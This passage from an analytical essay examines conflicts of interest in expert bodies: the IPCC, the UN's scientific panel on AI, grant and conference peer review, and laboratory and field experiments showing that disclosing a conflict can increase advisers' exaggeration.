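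It is much less clear whether oil company employees have changed what the IPCC writes. The Guardian's findings, as Rzeczpospolita reports them, are about the authors' ties, not their drafting. The previous assessment of ways to cut emissions offers a little evidence against a strong effect. Although industry employees had contributed, the full report discussed how fossil fuel companies influence policy and rebutted some of their favourite arguments, according to Truthout. The summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line, omitted that analysis. This suggests that unwelcome material may survive drafting by scientists more easily than approval by governments, but a single example can't establish it, and nobody knows what the chapters would have said with different authors.

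A better test is possible, because the IPCC releases its drafts and reviewers' comments after it finishes a report. Researchers could take passages on subjects that matter to oil producers, such as carbon capture, and ask independent experts to rate each draft against the published evidence without knowing who wrote it. They could see whether chapters with industry authors moved further from the evidence than similar chapters without them. There would be few chapters to compare, and the authors' influence on one another would make the results less clear, but the test would still be more informative than a list of the authors' employers.

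Government employees pose a related difficulty. According to the Guardian, an IPCC vice-chair works for the Saudi government and represents it in climate negotiations. Under the policy, people who help prepare a report should avoid approving the same text on behalf of a government, but this does not stop them from negotiating for that government elsewhere.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, through resolution A/RES/79/325. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. More than 2,600 people applied. The Secretary-General recommended a list of 40, with no more than two from any country, and the Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026.

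According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. On paper this is broader than the IPCC's policy, which covers only "significant and relevant" interests, and the word "personal" should include partners and close friends. But the FAQ does not explain who reviews the disclosures, when a member must recuse themselves or whether anyone can appeal. The IPCC has written rules on all three, which are needed to decide what to do about a disclosed interest.

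The United States requested a vote on the panel's appointment and objected that the panel was a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said that this person had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which raised serious concerns about a potential conflict of interest. The Assembly approved the whole list of members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026).

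A vote on 40 people at once is a poor way to deal with a concern about one of them. Governments could either accept the nominee or oppose the entire panel, and they had no finding from a neutral reviewer. The IPCC would have examined the person's form first and discussed a remedy, such as recusal from anything that affected the bank. An independent review would also have been useful to the nominee, because Ukraine has obvious reasons to object to a Russian. At the same meeting, the United Kingdom urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

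Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticized the panel's July preliminary report for naming the panel's funders without much further detail (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). The funders were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The report did not give amounts or conditions, separate money from help in kind, or include declarations of individual members' interests.

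Tucker and colleagues added that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. But the missing details matter, because a fund that pays for one workshop has little power over a panel, while one that pays for half of its staff could cause serious trouble by withdrawing. Readers who see only the fund's name cannot tell how much the panel depends on it. Information about the members is also incomplete. The UN's website mentions that Yoshua Bengio, one of the two co-chairs, is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety. For less famous members, readers may have to piece together jobs, grants and shareholdings on their own.

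The researchers also asked why the report gave so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and less to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They noticed that these priorities resembled the research interests of some prominent members, whose integrity they did not doubt. Publishing the members' finances would not address this complaint, which is about bias. The IPCC's remedy would be to balance the people who write each chapter. Tucker and colleagues proposed that the panel also explain how it chooses its priorities and present disagreements openly. The preliminary report noted only that "no member endorses every point", without explaining what the members disagreed about.

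They also worried about the panel's evidence. The report warned that AI developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relied heavily on results from developers and groups close to them. Even a panel whose members had no ties to industry would have this problem, because the companies control much of the relevant information.

The AI panel may be better protected from government influence than the IPCC. Tucker and colleagues consider governments' line-by-line approval of summaries the IPCC's most serious weakness, and were unsure whether the AI panel would face something similar. According to the UN's FAQ, the AI panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and its secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Tucker and colleagues still want a firmer separation, because the secretariat sits within a UN office with its own policy mandate.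 They also suggest that donors pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work.

Haste may explain some of these gaps. The members first met on 3 March and had to report by early July, whereas the IPCC took about a year to write its policy and procedures. Publishing the members' declarations, as the EU already does for its own AI panel, would be a quick improvement. Tucker and colleagues also recommend a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal. If the UN creates one, it should probably revive the IPCC task group's 2011 idea of appointing outside specialists. The panel has only 40 members, so a committee drawn from it would have to judge people it works with every week.

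Tucker and colleagues ended their article by disclosing their ties. Virginia Dignum had belonged to the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the researchers' laboratory has grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. The editors of Tech Policy Press, which published the article, added that they too had received money from the Omidyar Network.

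## Peer review: reviewers who know the people they judge

Grant reviewers usually work in the applicants' field, so they often know the applicants or have used their work. The studies of FDA votes are mainly about money, but researchers who study peer review have measured other ties, such as whether a reviewer has cited the applicant, written papers with them or supervised their doctorate. Reviewers with such ties seem to know more about the applicant's work and to judge it more generously. Distant ties may do more good than harm, but the closest ones appear to lead to worse decisions.

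### Which ties count

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, follows a federal regulation, 42 CFR part 52h. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of science, lists potentially disqualifying ties in its proposal guide, and the table uses the 2024 edition. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that received more than 20,000 papers in 2025, revises its instructions every year, so the last column shows its usual practice.

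| Tie to the applicant or author | NIH | NSF | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author or collaborator | Three years | Four years, or two for co-editors | Three years |
| Same institution | Current employer, or one the reviewer is negotiating with | Current or prospective employer, and a former employer for one year | Three years |
| Doctoral adviser or student | Three years after they last worked together | No time limit | Counts |
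| Family | Spouse, domestic partner, parent, sibling or child | Spouse, parent, sibling or child | Counts |
| Close friend | Not on the list, but officials can treat it as an appearance issue | Counts if the reviewer thinks it might affect their judgement or seem to | Counts if the relationship is close |

The two agencies differ most on doctoral advisers. A reviewer who finished her doctorate ten years ago and has not worked with her adviser since could probably judge his application at NIH, but NSF would still treat the relationship as a conflict. NSF's rule seems more realistic, since few people become indifferent to the person who supervised their doctorate. Neither agency specifies how long a past friendship counts as a conflict, and both rely largely on reviewers to disclose friendships.

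A reviewer with a conflict normally stays out of the discussion and does not score the application. NIH can grant a waiver if it has no other practical way to get expert advice and the conflict is not serious enough to undermine that advice. If the applicant belongs to the review committee, NIH sends the application to a different committee, because it assumes that people who meet regularly form relationships.

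### Reviewers who had cited the applicant

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li tested whether reviewers' closeness to an applicant's work helps or hurts their evaluation. She analysed 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for NIH's main research grant, worth $1.7 million on average. NIH already barred co-authors, advisers and colleagues from reviewing, so she studied a weaker tie that the rules allowed. She counted a reviewer and an applicant as connected if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

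She also needed a measure of how good each application was, including the ones NIH rejected. Applicants for this grant have often nearly finished the first part of the research, and they tend to publish it whether or not they get the grant. Li searched for papers by the same applicant, on the same topic, that appeared within a year of the review, because a grant could hardly have paid for papers that came out so soon. She counted how often other scientists had cited them by 2008.

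Good scientists get more citations from everyone, including reviewers, so a simple comparison would exaggerate any favouritism. Li got around this by comparing applicants considered at the same NIH committee meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent members. An average meeting had 17 permanent members, who serve for four years, and 13 temporary ones. The two groups had similar research records, but permanent members typically gave the first assessment of eight to ten applications each, compared with one or two for temporary members.

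About 21 per cent of applicants won a grant. Before any adjustment, an applicant's chance was 3.3 percentage points higher for each permanent member connected to them. The increase was only 0.7 points in Li's stricter comparison, and about 0.5 points after she accounted for the quality of the application. She attributes the remaining 0.5 points to bias, a small effect roughly equal to that of 70 more citations.

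Connected reviewers were also better at telling good applications from bad ones. Another 100 citations raised an applicant's chance by about 1.1 points if the connected reviewer was a permanent member and by 0.7 points if the reviewer was temporary, a gain in accuracy of more than 50 per cent. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) report in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* that a 2015 version of the study put the gain at 30 per cent.

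Li then estimated which applications NIH would have funded if committees had treated connected applicants like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions changed, and the funded research produced 2 to 3 per cent fewer publications and citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) describes this as the loss from excluding connected reviewers, but Li's calculation kept those reviewers on the committees and removed only the effects of both their favour and their extra knowledge. If NIH excluded these reviewers, it would have to replace them, and the result would depend on the replacements.

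The published version, Li (2017), is more cautious than the draft and concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. An estimated loss of 2 or 3 per cent is a reasonable argument against recusing everyone who has cited an applicant, but it does not support admitting co-authors and advisers, whom NIH had already excluded. Committee quality also mattered more than these connections. In the worst quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to win.

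Citations are an imperfect measure too. If a group of researchers fund and cite one another, their work will look good by both measures. Li told the American Economic Association that a field resembling an old boys' club may discourage newcomers, especially those from minorities and less prominent institutions. Her estimate can't include research by people who never applied.

### Random error against a fixed lean

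In Li's model, a reviewer judges an application's quality imperfectly and advises a committee. An unconnected reviewer recommends the application if he thinks it is good enough. A connected reviewer judges quality more accurately but also wants the applicant to win, so she recommends some applications that fall slightly short. The committee still benefits from her advice if this bias is small, but does better to ignore her if it is too large.

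Suppose a funder receives equal numbers of weak applications, which deserve 64 points, and strong ones, which deserve 76. The pass mark is 70. A reviewer with no connection to the applicants is unbiased, but his score can be up to 20 points too high or too low, with every error in that range equally likely. A reviewer who knows the applicants has a random error of at most 10 points either way, but she also adds a fixed number of points to every score.

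The unconnected reviewer passes a weak application if he overrates it by more than 6 points. Such errors make up 14 points of his 40-point error range, or 35 per cent. The same method gives the other figures.

| Reviewer | Weak applications passed | Strong applications failed | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Connected, adds 4 points | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Connected, adds 10 points | 70% | 0% | 35% |
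| Connected, adds 14 points | 90% | 0% | 45% |

The connected reviewer makes fewer mistakes as long as she adds less than 10 points. That limit depends on how many applications are weak. If there are four weak applications for every strong one, it drops to just under 5 points, because she has more chances to pass an application she should reject.

Even when she adds only 4 points, she passes more weak applications than the unconnected reviewer. This may be acceptable for grants, because she never misses a strong project. It would be less acceptable for someone who checks whether an AI model is safe to release, because approving a dangerous model could do far more harm than delaying a safe one. An evaluator with friends at the company could make fewer mistakes overall than an unconnected one and still approve more dangerous models.

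A funder can also reduce random error by hiring more reviewers. If four unconnected reviewers make independent errors, their average score has about half the typical error of one reviewer, which matches the connected reviewer's precision without the bias. This costs more, and it fails if all four have the same gap in their knowledge. Adding connected reviewers does not help in the same way, because averaging doesn't remove a bias they share.

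### Promotion by lottery in Spain

Spain unintentionally created a good test of the effect of closer ties. From 2002 to 2006, academics had to pass a national competition in their discipline to become associate or full professors at public universities. After the candidates had applied, officials chose seven evaluators by drawing numbered balls from a drum. One candidate could therefore have a friend on the committee by chance, while an equally good candidate had none.

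Spanish law required evaluators to step down if they had a personal interest, a family tie, or a well-known friendship or enmity with a candidate, but few did. Using the records of 967 competitions, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012) calculated in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* that the lottery assigned 832 professors to committees that would judge their own doctoral students, and that only 22 of them resigned.

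The table shows how much each tie raised a candidate's chance of promotion. There were about ten candidates for every position, so the third column applies the increase to a 10 per cent chance.

| Tie to a committee member | Increase in chance of promotion | A 10% chance becomes | Research record of those promoted, compared with others promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral adviser or co-author | 78% | 18% | Worse before and after |
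| Colleague at the same university | 35% | 14% | Worse before and after |
| Weak tie, such as a member of the candidate's thesis committee | 19% | 12% | Better in the next five years |

Having an adviser or co-author on the committee helped a candidate about as much as having a research record one standard deviation stronger. Candidates' later records suggest that evaluators with weak ties to them recognised promising people others might have missed. Evaluators with strong ties mostly seem to have chosen weaker researchers.

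Favouritism may not be the whole explanation, since a former adviser may know things that a list of publications does not show, such as whether a candidate is a generous colleague or a patient supervisor. Zinovyeva and Bagues doubt that such knowledge accounts for such a large gap, because evaluators in a survey named publications in major journals as the most important factor in promotion. In the published version (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015), they conclude that among advisers, colleagues and co-authors, bias outweighed any useful knowledge.

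Both the Spanish study and Li's found that distant connections can carry useful information. Their results also support the usual recusal rules for advisers and co-authors. The right look-back period is less clear, since neither study measured how quickly a tie fades. Hu and Huang (2022), in *Connections and Scientific Grants*, found a similar pattern at China's main science funder, where applicants with ties to a panel member were more likely to win grants and closer ties were associated with a larger advantage.

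### What remains after recusal

Recusing a reviewer who has a tie to an applicant may not be enough to prevent favoritism. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold examined 114 applications for fellowships from Sweden's Medical Research Council in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997). The council did not let reviewers score applicants they were associated with, but applicants with a tie to a committee member still received higher scores from the other members than applicants with similar publication records and no tie. This advantage was about as large as men's advantage over women.

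In *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2008), Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the analysis with applications from 2004. Women now scored about 10 per cent higher than comparable men, so the bias against women had disappeared or even reversed. But applicants with a tie to a reviewer still scored about 15 per cent higher.

Committee members may go easy on a colleague's student because they like the colleague or hope for the same treatment later. Or applicants who work with committee members may be better than their publications suggest. Neither Swedish study had a lottery, so neither can rule this out. But NIH's practice of sending a member's own application to another committee still seems sensible, and a small AI panel could do the same with a close colleague's work, though it would need to find a second group that was less close to the first.

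Reviewers may also favour people they have never met. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) studied the reviews of 7,981 manuscripts at the journal PLOS ONE. It measured closeness in steps through the network of co-authors, so that a co-author's co-author is two steps away. Reviewers gave better scores to authors who were closer to them. Scores differed noticeably even between distant and very distant reviewers, who had little reason to do anyone a favour.

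A likely reason is that scientists in the same part of the network learned the same methods and share ideas about what good work looks like. This is mostly bias, so recusing close contacts would not remove it. Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers from different professional networks. In AI safety, this could mean adding a security engineer or a statistician who has never worked with the field's main research groups.

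### Experts who mark harshly

In *Intellectual Distance, Novelty, and Resource Allocation in Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found that reviewers gave lower scores to research proposals closer to their own field. The study covered 2,130 pairs of reviewers and proposals, with reviewers assigned at random and applicants' names hidden. The pattern did not look like an attempt to hold back rivals. Boudreau and colleagues think the scores were lower because specialists notice more problems.

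Gallo and colleagues found much the same when reviewers knew who the applicants were. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications, in which reviewers also rated their own expertise. Reviewers with more expertise were harsher, with the most expert scoring applications about 0.8 points worse on a five-point scale than the least expert. The gap was smaller for senior reviewers and for senior applicants, perhaps because people who have been in a field for longer rely more on what they know about one another. This is only a guess, because the study did not measure social ties.

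The two studies measured different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict Li's. A reviewer can know a subject thoroughly without having any reason to like a particular applicant. Li's reviewers had used the applicant's research and discussed the applications as a committee, while Gallo's worked alone after staff had checked them for conflicts. The ideal reviewer may therefore know the subject well but not the people. Such reviewers are easier to find in biomedicine than in AI safety.

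Gallo and colleagues also show roughly how large random error can be. Differences between the applications explained only 23 per cent of the variation in scores, and the rest came from the reviewers and from chance. Both reviewers gave a fundable score to only about a third of the top 15 per cent of applications. Pairs with more expertise disagreed slightly more than others. This counts against the assumption that knowledge makes judgements more precise, although two experts who disagree can still be more accurate on average than two outsiders.

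### What reviewers worry about

Reviewers and applicants in a French public programme for hospital research worried more about rivalries and friendships than about money. Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation*, interviewed 98 people involved in the programme, and 73 raised non-financial conflicts without prompting. Few mentioned money, and many of those who did thought it a minor problem. Companies have little at stake in most of these grants, so the result may not apply to drug approval or AI.

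The most common complaint, from 49 people, was that specialists favoured their own discipline. Some of this is bias; a neurologist, for example, may sincerely believe that neurology deserves more money. Another 28 people mentioned personal rivalry or cronyism, and one reviewer admitted that "we are lenient with the people we know". These are perceptions, and the applicants who complained could not prove that a conflict had affected a decision.

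The programme had no formal procedure for non-financial conflicts, so reviewers made their own rules. Of the 26 who said they had faced one, nine always refused to review, nine accepted and tried to be impartial, and eight decided case by case. Two would refuse if they disliked the applicant or project but not if they liked them. Because the money is limited, a favour to one applicant leaves less for the others, even if it feels generous.

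Knowing the applicant can also make a reviewer more willing to take part. In *Peer reviewers' dilemmas*, Vallée-Tourangeau, Wheelock and colleagues (2022) asked 16 grant reviewers to think aloud about applications they had recently assessed. One was willing to accept the invitation partly because they had met the applicant at conferences and the results would affect their own research. A funder that lets reviewers decide for themselves may therefore attract some of the reviewers it should worry about.

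Twenty-six of the French participants suggested hiding applicants' names, which was the most popular idea. Some reviewers replied that they could guess the names anyway, and that they needed to know whether a team was capable of doing the work. Hiding names would be even harder in AI safety evaluations, because a specialist can often recognise a company's model from its behaviour. Another 18 people suggested reviewers from abroad, and some proposed methodologists for disciplines where everyone knows everyone. An AI safety panel could adopt either of these ideas more easily than it could hide names. Only six people suggested publishing reviewers' conflicts of interest.

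### Collusion at conferences

Most recusal rules depend on people reporting their ties honestly, but some people at large computer science conferences have deliberately hidden theirs. Reviewers at these conferences are often authors too. They bid for the submitted papers they would like to review, and software then assigns papers based on the bids, the reviewers' expertise and their declared conflicts.

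*Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (2021), by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, describes how groups of researchers exploit this system. Members tell one another which papers they wrote, defeating the rule that hides authors' names. They conceal their conflicts, bid to review one another's papers and give them favourable reviews. They may not even need to lie about their careers, since friends at different universities who have never published together have no shared employer or paper to declare.

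Many people fail to report ties even though they have no plan to cheat. In *Frequency and Type of Conflicts of Interest*, Gallo, LeMaster and Glisson (2015) studied the review of 282 biomedical applications. Reviewers reported only 35 per cent of the conflicts that came to light, and staff found the rest by reading CVs and application documents. Most of the conflicts involved a shared institution or a collaboration, and reviewers may not have thought them important enough to mention.

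Software can do much of the searching for conflicts of interest. It can find recent co-authors in publication databases, compare employment histories and match email domains. It works less well for people with common names, and it depends on up-to-date profiles. It also misses people in industry who worked together for years without publishing. Friendships, romantic relationships and shared homes rarely appear in these databases, and a search wide enough to find them would seriously intrude on people's privacy.

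Conferences could look for suspicious bids instead, but this is difficult because honest specialists also bid for papers on the same few topics. Steven Jecmen and colleagues tested several detection methods in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024). In one dataset, colluders could get assigned up to 30 per cent of one another's papers without being detected. When ten colluders bid for all of one another's papers, the best method's list of suspects overlapped with the real group by at most 31 per cent, so an organiser who acted on it would accuse many innocent people.

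Random assignment is more promising because it makes collusion less rewarding without anyone having to identify the colluders. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Paper Assignments* (2020), Jecmen and colleagues capped each reviewer's chance of getting any particular paper at 50 per cent. The assignments still achieved more than 90 per cent of the best possible score for matching reviewers' expertise to papers. This is feasible for a conference with thousands of reviewers, but not for an AI panel with three qualified people.

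A database search is still an easy first step for a small panel, but a clean result does not prove that reviewers are independent. Before Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, such a search would have shown that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano had written a paper together, but not that they lived with the man who investigated the grant.

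## Experiments on what disclosure does

Telling people about a conflict of interest can leave them worse off. In several laboratory experiments, advisers exaggerated more when their listeners knew about the conflict, and the listeners did not correct for it enough. Disclosure did help when advisers could avoid the conflict. In a large trial at a medical journal, disclosure made no measurable difference.

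The effect of disclosure may depend on who receives it. An ethics office or a funder's lawyers can take someone off a task. Fellow panel members usually can't, but they can allow for the interest when they weigh that person's arguments. Members of the public can only decide how far to trust the result. The IPCC's confidential forms go to people who can act, and Open Philanthropy's staff kept reporting their relationships to such people after the funder stopped publishing them in 2017. The listeners in the best-known experiment were more like the public, since they knew little and had no power over their advisers.

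### The jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to guess how much money was in a jar. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full design and figures. Each of the 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University was either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined six jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator received one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and made a guess.

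Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error. Some advisers earned money on the same scale, so they also wanted the guess to be accurate. The other advisers had a conflict of interest, because they earned more if the estimator guessed too high, from $1 for a guess 50 cents to a dollar over the true value up to $5.50 for one more than $5 over. One group of estimators did not know this. Another group saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion, disclosing that the adviser's pay depended on how high they guessed.

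| Average per jar | Same interests | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators became more sceptical, but the typical gap between the suggestion and their guess grew by only about $2.50, which could be due to chance. They made larger errors and earned less, though the fall in pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

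The average guess after disclosure in the table, $18.14, makes the guesses look more accurate than they were. It is close to the jars' average value of $18.16 because guesses that were much too high cancelled out others that were much too low. People also tend to underestimate the value of coins in a jar, as the advisers without a conflict did, so inflated advice partly corrected a common mistake. The experiment is therefore better evidence that disclosure made guesses less reliable than that it made them too high.

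Cain and his colleagues dealt with this problem in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who disclosed it suggested about $255,000. Estimators who saw the disclosure discounted the advice by about $14,000 more, again too little to offset the $19,000 increase. They earned over a third less than those who didn't see one, and this time the difference was statistically significant.

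In both experiments, participants learned the true values in the later rounds, but this did not noticeably help the estimators. With only two or three such rounds, they may not have had enough time to learn.

### Why advisers exaggerate and listeners correct too little

Cain and his colleagues suggest that disclosure gives advisers a moral licence to exaggerate. Most people feel some guilt about misleading a listener who trusts them, but exaggeration can seem fair once the listener knows about the conflict. Advisers may also exaggerate strategically, raising their figure because they expect the listener to discount it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, and the two can easily operate together.

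Listeners rarely know how much to subtract to correct for the extra exaggeration, because a disclosure reveals that the adviser gains from a high guess but not how much the adviser has exaggerated. People also find it hard to ignore a number they have heard. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions on topics such as the population of the United States. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low, and their own answers moved towards it. A warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high or low answer made no significant difference.

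The 2011 study also found that listeners corrected for bias better when they saw biased and unbiased advice side by side. An AI panel could ask someone without ties to the company for a second assessment and read the two together. That would probably be more useful than asking members to discount a colleague's opinion by some unknown amount.

### Pressure to follow advice

Panel members usually know one another and discuss their views face to face, unlike the participants in the coin experiment. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain studied the effects of disclosure when the adviser is present.

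In the first experiment, 120 pairs of strangers met beside a research truck in Pittsburgh. One person in each pair, the chooser, read the lists of small prizes for two lotteries and advice from the other person, the adviser, then picked a lottery. In an earlier test, 98 per cent of people had preferred lottery A. Most of the advisers had a conflict of interest, because they would get a prize draw of their own only if the chooser picked lottery B.

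Without disclosure, 42 per cent of the choosers whose advisers had a conflict picked B. When the adviser disclosed the conflict, 76 per cent did, although they trusted the advice less. They also felt more uncomfortable about refusing and more pressure to help the adviser. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar. Once both people know that the adviser will gain from B, choosing A means openly turning down a request. The effect was no weaker in a second experiment with more valuable prizes, worth up to $50, where disclosure raised the share choosing B from 30 to 75 per cent.

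Later experiments changed who disclosed the conflict and whether the adviser watched the decision. The first three rows of the table come from one experiment and the last four from another, in which the advisers' reward was slightly different.

| Who disclosed the conflict | Where the chooser decided | Share choosing the worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser | In front of the adviser | 77% |
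| A third party, and the adviser knew | In front of the adviser | 60% |
| A third party, and the adviser did not know | In front of the adviser | 43% |
| Nobody | In private | 12% |
| The adviser | In private | 42% |
| Nobody | In front of the adviser, with a private chance to change | 21%, then 21% |
| The adviser | In front of the adviser, with a private chance to change | 71%, then 41% |

Privacy and a chance to reconsider both greatly reduced the pressure. But even in private, people who had heard the disclosure were more than three times as likely to choose the worse lottery as people who had not.

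This is partly because the design let the choosers see for themselves which lottery was better, so they had little to gain from learning about the conflict. In a final experiment, each lottery included a mystery prize that only the adviser knew about, which made the advice more valuable. Disclosure still raised the share choosing B, from 55 to 82 per cent.

There was also some evidence of moral licence in the first experiment. If the chooser picked B, the adviser could privately choose either lottery for their own draw. Of the advisers who had disclosed their conflict, 62 per cent took A, the lottery they had mostly advised against, compared with 33 per cent of those who had not disclosed it. Perhaps disclosure made them feel they no longer had to justify their advice to themselves. The experiment with larger prizes showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be due to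 chance.

After a disclosure, people may also worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation, as Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) describe in *Insinuation Anxiety*. Their four experiments included nonfinancial conflicts. Suppose a panel member says that her husband works for an AI company but that she considers its model safe. A colleague who disagrees might hesitate to say so, because he could seem to be calling her dishonest and he has to work with her again next month.

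At FDA meetings, an official announces members' waivers at the start, which looks sensible given these experiments. Karnofsky was honest to disclose his marriage at the start of meetings, but doing so himself put his listeners in the position that caused problems in the experiments. A panel's secretariat could instead send everyone a written list of interests beforehand.

Members could also vote in private. A permanently secret ballot would prevent research like that done on FDA votes, but the panel could publish the votes later. The private decisions in the experiment were similar, because advisers learned the result only after the chooser had left. Panel members would see one another again, so the benefit might be smaller than in the experiment.

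### When advisers can avoid the conflict

In all of these experiments, advisers with a conflict of interest could not decline it. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) gave them that option. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only a small corner and had to guess the total.

The first experiment, which had 97 pairs and no way to avoid the conflict, reproduced the earlier result. Advisers overstated the true number of dots, 409, by an average of 29 without disclosure and 92 with it. The listeners' guesses were too high by 14 dots without disclosure and 100 with it.

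In the second experiment, advisers could choose to be paid $5 if the listener's guess was accurate or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. The second option created a conflict of interest, and the share of advisers who chose it fell from 63 to 33 per cent when they had to disclose their choice. With disclosure, the share of listeners whose guesses were within ten dots of the right answer rose from 14 to 35 per cent.

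A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, had a similar result. Without disclosure, 39 per cent of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 24 per cent when disclosure was voluntary and 16 per cent when it was compulsory. In the voluntary condition, everyone who turned the conflict down chose to say so. But advisers who accepted the conflict despite compulsory disclosure exaggerated about as much as those who accepted it in secret, so listeners benefited mainly because fewer advisers had a conflict.

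*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) reviews studies that found mixed effects from American laws on drug companies' payments to doctors. A disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs, including generic ones. The federal law of 2012 hardly changed average payments, but companies began paying more money to fewer doctors. Another study found that in states that required public disclosure, payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose among those who had accepted more. Disclosure may therefore lead people with small ties to give them up, since they have little to lose, while people with large ties keep theirs.

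A disclosure rule is likely to be most useful if an AI evaluator knows about it before she accepts a consulting contract. It comes too late to deter conflicts from family ties and past jobs, so the panel may need to recuse her for those. Grants are harder to classify because a small organisation could in theory refuse Coefficient Giving's money, but it might have to close.

### Journal reviewers who saw authors' interests

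Students may respond to disclosures differently from experts doing their ordinary work. The best evidence on experts comes from *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), a randomized trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The trial covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers between 2014 and 2018. Software randomly chose whether a paper's first reviewer would see the authors' declarations of interests, and then alternated for later reviewers. The main analysis used the 888 papers that received at least one review from someone who saw the declarations and at least one from someone who did not.

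Reviewers who saw the declarations gave the papers an average score of 2.74 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.70. For the 319 papers whose authors declared an interest, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. If anything, reviewers who knew about the interests scored papers slightly higher, though this could be chance. The journal's editors had earlier said that a difference of about 0.4 might change their decision on a paper, and the trial was easily large enough to detect a difference of that size.

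In a later survey, 78 per cent of the reviewers who had received a declaration remembered it, so most had not simply overlooked it. Reviewers said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them. But of those asked whether the declaration had affected their written comments, 81 per cent answered "not at all".

John and colleagues point out that nobody had told reviewers what to do with the information. A reviewer who learns that a drug company paid for a study might lower the score, check the statistics more carefully or ask for another opinion. The reviewers may also have been right to change nothing, if they had judged each paper on its methods and found no bias to correct. The trial had no independent measure of the papers' quality, so it can't show whether they were right.

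An earlier experiment suggested that disclosure matters a great deal. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, asked hospital clinicians to read about a fictional antidepressant study. Those who read a version with several conflicts rated it about 31 per cent less credible. But people who know they are in an experiment may give the answer they think is expected, and the conflicts in a made-up case can be unusually obvious, so the trial with real manuscripts is a better guide to what a busy expert will do.

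### Which results apply to which audience

The journal's reviewers resemble fellow panel members, since they understand the subject but can't remove an author's conflict. The editors are more like a body that can act on a conflict. They saw the declarations for every paper, so the trial did not test how disclosure affected them, but they rejected no papers over a declared conflict.

The experiments on guesses and lotteries are weak evidence against confidential disclosure to such a body. A funder's lawyer who learns that a grantmaker is married to an applicant can give the application to someone else instead of working out how much to discount the grantmaker's recommendation. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, came closer to this situation by testing whether sanctions could offset the harm from disclosure. According to Sah and colleagues'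 summary of the result, disclosure may reduce bias if sanctions are available. An expert whom the lawyers have cleared might still feel free to argue her side harder, but these experiments did not test that.

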